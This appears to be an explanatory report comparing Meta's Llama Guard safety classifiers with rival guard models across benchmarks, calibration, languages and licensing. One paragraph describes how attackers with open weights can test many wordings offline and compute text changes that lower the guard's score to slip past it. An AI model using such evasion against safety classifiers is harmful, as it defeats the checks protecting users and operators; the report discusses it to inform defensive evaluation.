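By Meta's own figures, Llama Guard 4 missed 31% of unsafe replies in English and 57% in the seven other languages. Its largest improvement, on multiple images, is partly due to how Meta ran the comparison. The older vision model accepts only one image, so Meta gave it only the last one.

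Meta suggests that developers check prompts, replies or both. Checking the prompt stops a harmful exchange before the chatbot answers, while checking only the reply gives the chatbot a chance to answer a dangerous question safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts prevented more violations but also caused more refusals.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page describes Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for Llama Guard 3-8B and the vision model. According to the page, text that accompanies an image should be in English, and the model cannot classify an image without text and does not support AI-generated images. Mozilla.ai left version 4 out of its text-only wrapper because the model needs image-processing software that the wrapper does not include.

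### How far the scores depend on the test

Each time Meta released a new version, it retested the previous one on a new test set, and the old model's score fell.

| Model | F1 at its own release | F1 in its successor's card |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.872 on prompts, 0.884 on responses | 0.665 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.915 | 0.877 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B, English responses | 0.939 | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 3-11B Vision, single image | 0.88 (average over categories) | 0.30 |

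Meta attributes the first drop to the move from 6 categories to 11, several of which were new to the original model. The second drop is harder to interpret because the 0.877 is for English replies, while Meta does not specify in its card for version 2 whether the 0.915 is for prompts, replies or both. The two scores may therefore measure different tasks. GPT-4's score barely changed between the same two tables, from 0.796 to 0.805, which suggests that the newer test suited Llama Guard 2 less well rather than being harder in general.

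Part of the fall from 0.939 to 0.53 comes from averaging, because Meta gave rare categories the same weight as common ones in the version 4 card. Averaging can't explain the vision model's result, because the 0.88 is also an equally weighted average, calculated from the category scores on Microsoft's page. Even a model with no false alarms would need a recall of at least 78% to reach that F1, and Meta later measured 31%. Unless the two cards measured different tasks, the newer test set must be far more difficult or must follow a different reading of the policy. Developers can't tell which, because Meta has not described the set's contents or how it was labelled.

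The Llama Guard 4 model card does not compare the model with competitors. Meta argues that a direct comparison is not possible because rival models typically follow different policies. This argument has some merit, since the first Llama Guard lost about 0.2 in F1 when Meta changed the categories, and fine-tuning on BeaverTails closed the whole gap with MD-Judge. A rival's low score on Meta's test could likewise reflect only a different list of harms.

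But Meta had already used two methods that address the problem. When testing version 3, it gave GPT-4 the MLCommons categories in the prompt, and when testing version 2, it trained its own model on a competitor's data before comparing the two models. Either method would have worked in 2025 for at least some competitors. Without such a test, Meta's figures support only the claim that version 4 is generally better than version 3, with slightly lower recall outside English.

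### Purple Llama and the case for open safeguards

According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Mastering Llama Safety and Guardrails* (2026), Meta released the first Llama Guard through Purple Llama, its project for open safety tools, and later renamed the project Llama Protections. The collection also includes Prompt Guard, which looks for attacks in prompts, and Code Shield, which scans generated code for security flaws. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) presents a Llama model and Llama Guard as parts of a system for which the developer is responsible.

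Meta's main argument for openness is that no single guardrail can prevent every risk, so developers should be able to adapt the tools and combine them. Inan and colleagues published the first model's weights so that other researchers could build on them. Nvidia then retrained the model on its own categories, and Liu and colleagues could measure its calibration because they had access to the raw figures behind each verdict.

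Privacy is another advantage. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of Llama models that other people run. A hospital could therefore run Llama Guard itself and screen patients' messages without sending them to another company. Price is less of an advantage, since OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes a free service for text and images. However, developers who use that service have to send their users' messages to OpenAI.

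Llama Guard is less open than Meta's talk of an "open source approach" implies. In the same FAQ, Meta answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying they come under a "bespoke commercial license". Companies that build a product on a Llama model must display "Built with Llama", and nobody may use one to operate critical infrastructure. Developers who use a recent Llama model to train another model must start the new model's name with "Llama" if they distribute it.

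Meta does not license its multimodal Llama models, which read images as well as text, to companies or individuals based in the European Union, although they may use products that contain one. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal and comes under the Llama 4 licence, so the restriction appears to cover it. If it does, a French company that wanted to run Llama Guard itself would be limited to the text-only models from version 3 or earlier.

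Open weights also help attackers. Someone who has the weights can try thousands of wordings on their own computer, read the score for each and send only one that passes. They can also calculate which change to the text would lower the score most. An attacker could probe OpenAI's service too, but only without access to the weights, and OpenAI could see the attempts. Meta concedes in its model cards that attacks may bypass Llama Guard, but doesn't link the risk to open weights. For version 2, it cited *RigorLLM* as evidence that extra components, such as a filter that rejects improbable strings of text, can make detection reliable. Developers can also fine-tune the model privately, so an attack tuned to the public copy may not work on theirs.

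### Meta's safeguards in 2026

Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, is still the latest version in Meta's documentation. Meta has moved its main effort to a new family of models called Muse, but it has not announced an end to Llama Guard. In August 2026, its developer site still listed Llama Protections in the same menu as the Muse models.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a downloadable 30-billion-parameter model, on August 10, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). In the model card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* page, Meta strongly recommends "additional guardrails" but names none, and the list of released files includes no guard model. Meta tested Glimmer with filters on its prompts and replies but does not identify them in the card. For Llama 4, Meta had recommended Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield,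 according to ConductAtlas' *System-Level Protections Recommendation*.

Meta still uses separate classifiers in its own products. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the personal agent that Meta launched in September, which can read a user's email and run programs. An independent set of models and classifiers checks requests to the agent's main model and its responses for severe risks and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads). These checks run outside the part of the system that the agent controls.

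Developers who run Glimmer themselves can still put Llama Guard in front of it, since a guard model needs only the conversation. They could also give Glimmer a policy and have it judge conversations itself. Meta lists evaluating other models' outputs among Glimmer's intended uses, and the Apache 2.0 licence has none of the Llama licence's naming rules. But Glimmer is more than twice the size of Llama Guard 4 and always reasons before it answers, so it uses a lot of compute to produce a one-word verdict.

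## The case that it misses too much, from independent tests and rival models

Meta published no comparison between Llama Guard 4 and its rivals, but other researchers have run their own. They find that Llama Guard seldom flags harmless messages, but their main objection is that it lets too many harmful ones through. In a 2026 test, version 3 missed about a third of the harmful messages. Guard models from Alibaba, Nvidia and others score higher on many of the same public datasets. Version 4 also does worse than version 3 on most of those datasets, contrary to Meta's own results. Most of the testers were presenting their own guard models, so their choice of datasets and settings deserves as much attention as their scores.

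### Which error matters

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested every model on the same items and had no guard model to promote. The guard averages cover six public datasets, each with about 200 items, half of them harmful. The items include chatbot replies, harmless questions that sound dangerous, jailbreak-style prompts, offensive dialogues and statements about social groups. The last two columns apply each model's error rates to 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

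| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 66 | 475 |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | 13.1% | 10.9% | 89 | 1,297 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 3.8% | 50.2% | 50 | 376 |
| Aegis 7B (Nvidia) | 18.7% | 16.7% | 83 | 1,851 |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 82 | 3,257 |

WildGuard catches 23 or 24 more harmful messages than Llama Guard and raises 822 more false alarms, or about 35 for each extra catch. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful messages are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu combines the two in a formula:

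cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

If π is the share of messages that are harmful and one miss is as bad as λ false alarms, these two guards are equally good when λ is about 0.35 × (1 − π) / π. When 1% of messages are harmful, WildGuard is the better choice only if a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm. At 3.4%, the share that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic, a miss must be at least 10 times as bad. On a test set that is half harmful, the threshold is only 0.35, so balanced benchmarks favour the guard that flags more.

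WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their developers trained each on data that overlaps with the dataset of the same name. This doesn't explain WildGuard's lower miss rate. On the other five datasets, WildGuard missed at most 13% and Llama Guard at least 21%, even assuming that WildGuard missed nothing on its own dataset and Llama Guard missed everything on it.

Meta's fine-tuning probably contributed to the misses. On the same six datasets, Llama 3.1 8B, the general-purpose model Meta built Llama Guard 3-8B from, missed only 9% of harmful items but flagged 82% of harmless ones. Those figures are sensitive to wording. On one dataset, swapping the letters of the two answer options cut the model's false alarm rate from 97% to 33%. But the shift from false alarms to misses fits Meta's efforts to reduce false alarms in training.

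Llama Guard raised fewer false alarms than two rivals in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), which tested guards on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of them and Llama Guard 4 flagged 7%, compared with 20% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B and 23% for WildGuard.

Llama Guard is less reliable when a safe reply follows an unsafe prompt. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one. Llama Guard 3 flagged the replies 21 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompts, and Llama Guard 4 did so 13 points more often. The gap was larger for WildGuard (31 points) and Qwen3Guard (42 points), but less than one point for Nvidia's NemoGuard, which has separate templates for prompts and replies. A developer who uses Llama Guard to check only replies would therefore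 block some safe answers.

### Whether its scores can be trusted

A developer who finds the miss rate too high can lower the threshold, but this helps only if the model scores the missed messages higher than most safe ones. Lek and colleagues report AUPRC, which measures this ranking, and F1 at a threshold of 0.5. Each cell gives AUPRC, then F1.

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard-8B |
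|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (replies) | 0.890 / 0.678 | 0.894 / 0.698 | 0.931 / 0.841 | 0.936 / 0.866 |
| OpenAI's set | 0.873 / 0.791 | 0.794 / 0.737 | 0.852 / 0.726 | 0.862 / 0.685 |
| ToxicChat | 0.579 / 0.540 | 0.560 / 0.512 | 0.838 / 0.706 | 0.898 / 0.689 |

On BeaverTails, Llama Guard 3 trails WildGuard by 0.16 in F1 but only 0.04 in AUPRC. It ranks the replies fairly well, but its threshold for "unsafe" is too high, so a lower one should recover many of the misses. On ToxicChat, the AUPRC gap is 0.26 because Llama Guard scores many toxic messages lower than harmless ones, which no threshold can fix. But on OpenAI's dataset, Llama Guard 3 had the best F1 of the thirteen guards in the study.

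Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets and found them overconfident, particularly on jailbreak prompts and when the replies came from different chatbots. In a newer study, however, Llama Guard 3 had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.5%, just under the 10% that Liu and colleagues consider poor. Only LLaDA-Guard, the model Lek and colleagues introduced in that study, did better, at 8.8%. WildGuard had 10.9%, Llama Guard 4 had 12.7% and Qwen3Guard-8B had 13.8%.

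Llama Guard 3 leads WildGuard only because of the set of harmless prompts with alarming words. Without that set, its average expected calibration error (ECE) would be 9.8%, against 8.8% for WildGuard. WildGuard also had the lower error on Hu's balanced test, 9.2% against 15.5%. Llama Guard 3 tends to label messages safe with high confidence, so it looks well calibrated on mostly harmless data but badly calibrated where harm is common, as on BeaverTails, where its ECE was 26.6%.

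Confident mistakes are a more serious problem for Llama Guard 4, and ECE understates them. Lek and colleagues also measured negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A wrong verdict given with 99% confidence adds 4.6 to the sum, while a correct one adds 0.01. A model that gave every message a score of 0.5 would average 0.69. Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.47 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.69, by far the worst result in the study. Version 4 must have made some mistakes with near-total confidence, which developers would not catch if they sent only uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

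Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence. The developer divides the raw figures for "safe" and "unsafe" by a constant *T* before computing the score:

score = exp(*u*/*T*) / (exp(*s*/*T*) + exp(*u*/*T*))

If *s* exceeds *u* by 4, the score is 0.02 without scaling and 0.27 with *T* = 4. Hu found that choosing one suitable *T* for each general-purpose model cut its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Scaling makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't reduce the misses because it never changes which word has the higher figure. The message in the example is still "safe" at a threshold of 0.5.

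### Whose policy sets the labels

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares the guard built by Alibaba's Qwen team with Llama Guard on seven English datasets of prompts and seven of replies. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. For its headline average, the team used whichever mode scored better on each dataset, a choice developers could make only if they already had the labels. The last two rows, calculated from the team's results, each use one mode for every dataset.

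| Guard model | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.759 | 0.675 |
| WildGuard | 0.858 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode per dataset | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.862 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 0.863 | 0.824 |

When Qwen3Guard uses one mode throughout, its lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from 0.11 to 0.07 on prompts but stays at 0.12 or more on replies.

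The two modes also give the best support for Meta's argument that comparisons across policies are unfair. They differ only in how they treat borderline content. On Nvidia's Aegis dataset, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive dataset, loose mode scored higher, at 0.813 against 0.688 for strict mode. A difference of 0.15 between two guards on a single dataset may therefore reflect only a difference in strictness.

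Meta's argument doesn't explain everything. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.99 or higher on two sets of blatantly harmful prompts but only 0.538 on ToxicChat, where Qwen3Guard did better in both modes. Version 4 also scored below version 3 on all seven prompt datasets and six of the seven reply datasets, which policy differences can't easily explain because both versions use the same 14 categories. Lek and colleagues likewise measured a lower F1 for version 4 on five of six datasets, although version 4 did better in Meta's own test in English.

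Tests on the same dataset can give very different results. The Qwen team and Lek and colleagues got nearly identical F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and OpenAI's set. But on SafeRLHF, a dataset of chatbot replies, the Qwen team measured 0.452 and Lek and colleagues measured 0.886. WildGuard also scored higher in Lek and colleagues' test, at 0.924 compared with 0.642, so the cause is probably how each team selected or labelled the examples. WildGuard led Llama Guard 3 by 0.19 in the Qwen team's test and by 0.04 in Lek and colleagues' test.

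Rival developers also choose tests that suit their own designs. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter guard from the French company Mistral. The guard takes a single yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, instead of a list of categories. Its average F1 on text was 0.849, the same as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which takes a written policy and reasons before answering.

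To test how well models adapt to new policies, Calvi and colleagues wrote 52 narrow categories and paired each violation with a text that violates a neighbouring category instead. For example, a description of a kidnapping should get "no" when the question is about physical violence, so a guard that only recognizes kidnapping as harmful would lose points. Shieldstral scored 0.913 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.941. The test is useful for developers who need narrow rules, but it is a poor measure of how much harm Llama Guard misses, and Calvi and colleagues class Llama Guard 4 as a fixed-policy model.

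Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues that no single set of harm categories is correct, because the same content can be acceptable in a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental health platform. Meta could use the same argument to defend Llama Guard, but it is also a reason to prefer guards that reliably follow a new policy, an ability that was one of Llama Guard's original selling points.

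OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) does not compare gpt-oss-safeguard with Llama Guard. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 0.829 on OpenAI's dataset and 0.799 on ToxicChat, against 0.795 and 0.538 for Llama Guard 3 in a separate test by the Qwen team. OpenAI used its own policies for the first dataset and wrote a prompt for the second, so part of the gap may come from better instructions. OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its model, which uses a lot of time and compute.

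Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that guard models performed worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, so public datasets may overstate how well guard models perform in general.

### Languages and cultural context

Llama Guard 3-8B officially supports eight languages, while PolyGuard, a dataset from an outside research group, covers 17. The Qwen team, again testing a rival, reports these F1 scores on PolyGuard's replies.

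| Language | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.697 | 0.664 | 0.745 | 0.784 |
| Spanish | 0.672 | 0.553 | 0.717 | 0.773 |
| Chinese | 0.628 | 0.560 | 0.708 | 0.766 |
| Arabic | 0.626 | 0.468 | 0.444 | 0.772 |
| Japanese | 0.658 | 0.496 | 0.680 | 0.769 |
| Korean | 0.640 | 0.519 | 0.652 | 0.778 |
| Russian | 0.692 | 0.555 | 0.715 | 0.782 |

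Meta does not list the last five languages as supported, yet Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.65 in them, against 0.67 in Spanish, French and Italian. It already performs poorly on this dataset in English, and its scores change little from one language to the next. Version 4's scores drop much more outside English, including in Spanish, which it supports.

Calvi and colleagues combined PolyGuard with RTP-LX, another multilingual dataset, and also found large gaps. On prompts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.569 in English and 0.446 in Chinese, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored about 0.87 in both. Shieldstral scored 0.914 in English but 0.555 in Indonesian, so covering many languages is difficult for other small guards too.

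On RTP-LX prompts in 30 less common languages, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 0.839 in strict mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe, but 0.439 in loose mode, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 0.460. Much of Qwen3Guard's apparent advantage in those languages therefore depends on using strict mode.

There is less evidence on cultural context, because a translated question about bomb-making tests language but not local knowledge. The Qwen team's in-house Chinese dataset on politically sensitive topics is a closer test of that knowledge. On its prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.198 and WildGuard 0.178, while Qwen3Guard-8B reached 0.886 in strict mode. But Alibaba wrote the policy, which covers false claims about government actions, historical events and public figures. Among Meta's categories, only defamation and elections overlap with it. Llama Guard's low score shows that it cannot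 enforce Alibaba's political policy, which few developers outside China are likely to want, but the score is weak evidence about its grasp of Chinese culture.

### Current commercial tools

Developers can now pay for a general-purpose model and have it moderate messages. Hu included two of OpenAI's smaller models for reference. GPT-4.1 mini had a false alarm rate of 5.7% and a miss rate of 24.9%, GPT-5.4 mini had rates of 9.7% and 19.4%, and Llama Guard 3 had rates of 4.8% and 34.5%. The OpenAI averages include a seventh dataset, on everyday moral judgments, so the comparison is approximate. It still suggests that a cheap commercial model can miss less than Llama Guard 3 without raising as many false alarms as some open general-purpose models did in Hu's tests.

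The evidence on OpenAI's dedicated moderation service is weaker. *Binary safety classification on PGP Response*, a results table on the benchmark-score site Wizwand, lists an F1 of 0.63 for Llama Guard 3-8B, 0.60 for "Omni-moderation" (presumably OpenAI's current moderation model) and 0.49 for Llama Guard 4. These are second-hand figures from one dataset, and earlier tests on ToxicChat showed how far the API's F1 can move with the threshold. They give no reason to assume that the newest Llama Guard still beats OpenAI's free service.

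Perspective is still running but is no longer a realistic choice for a new project. Jigsaw planned to handle access requests only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a loss of research infrastructure as well as a product. After December 31, researchers will no longer be able to rerun Meta's 2023 comparison with Perspective.
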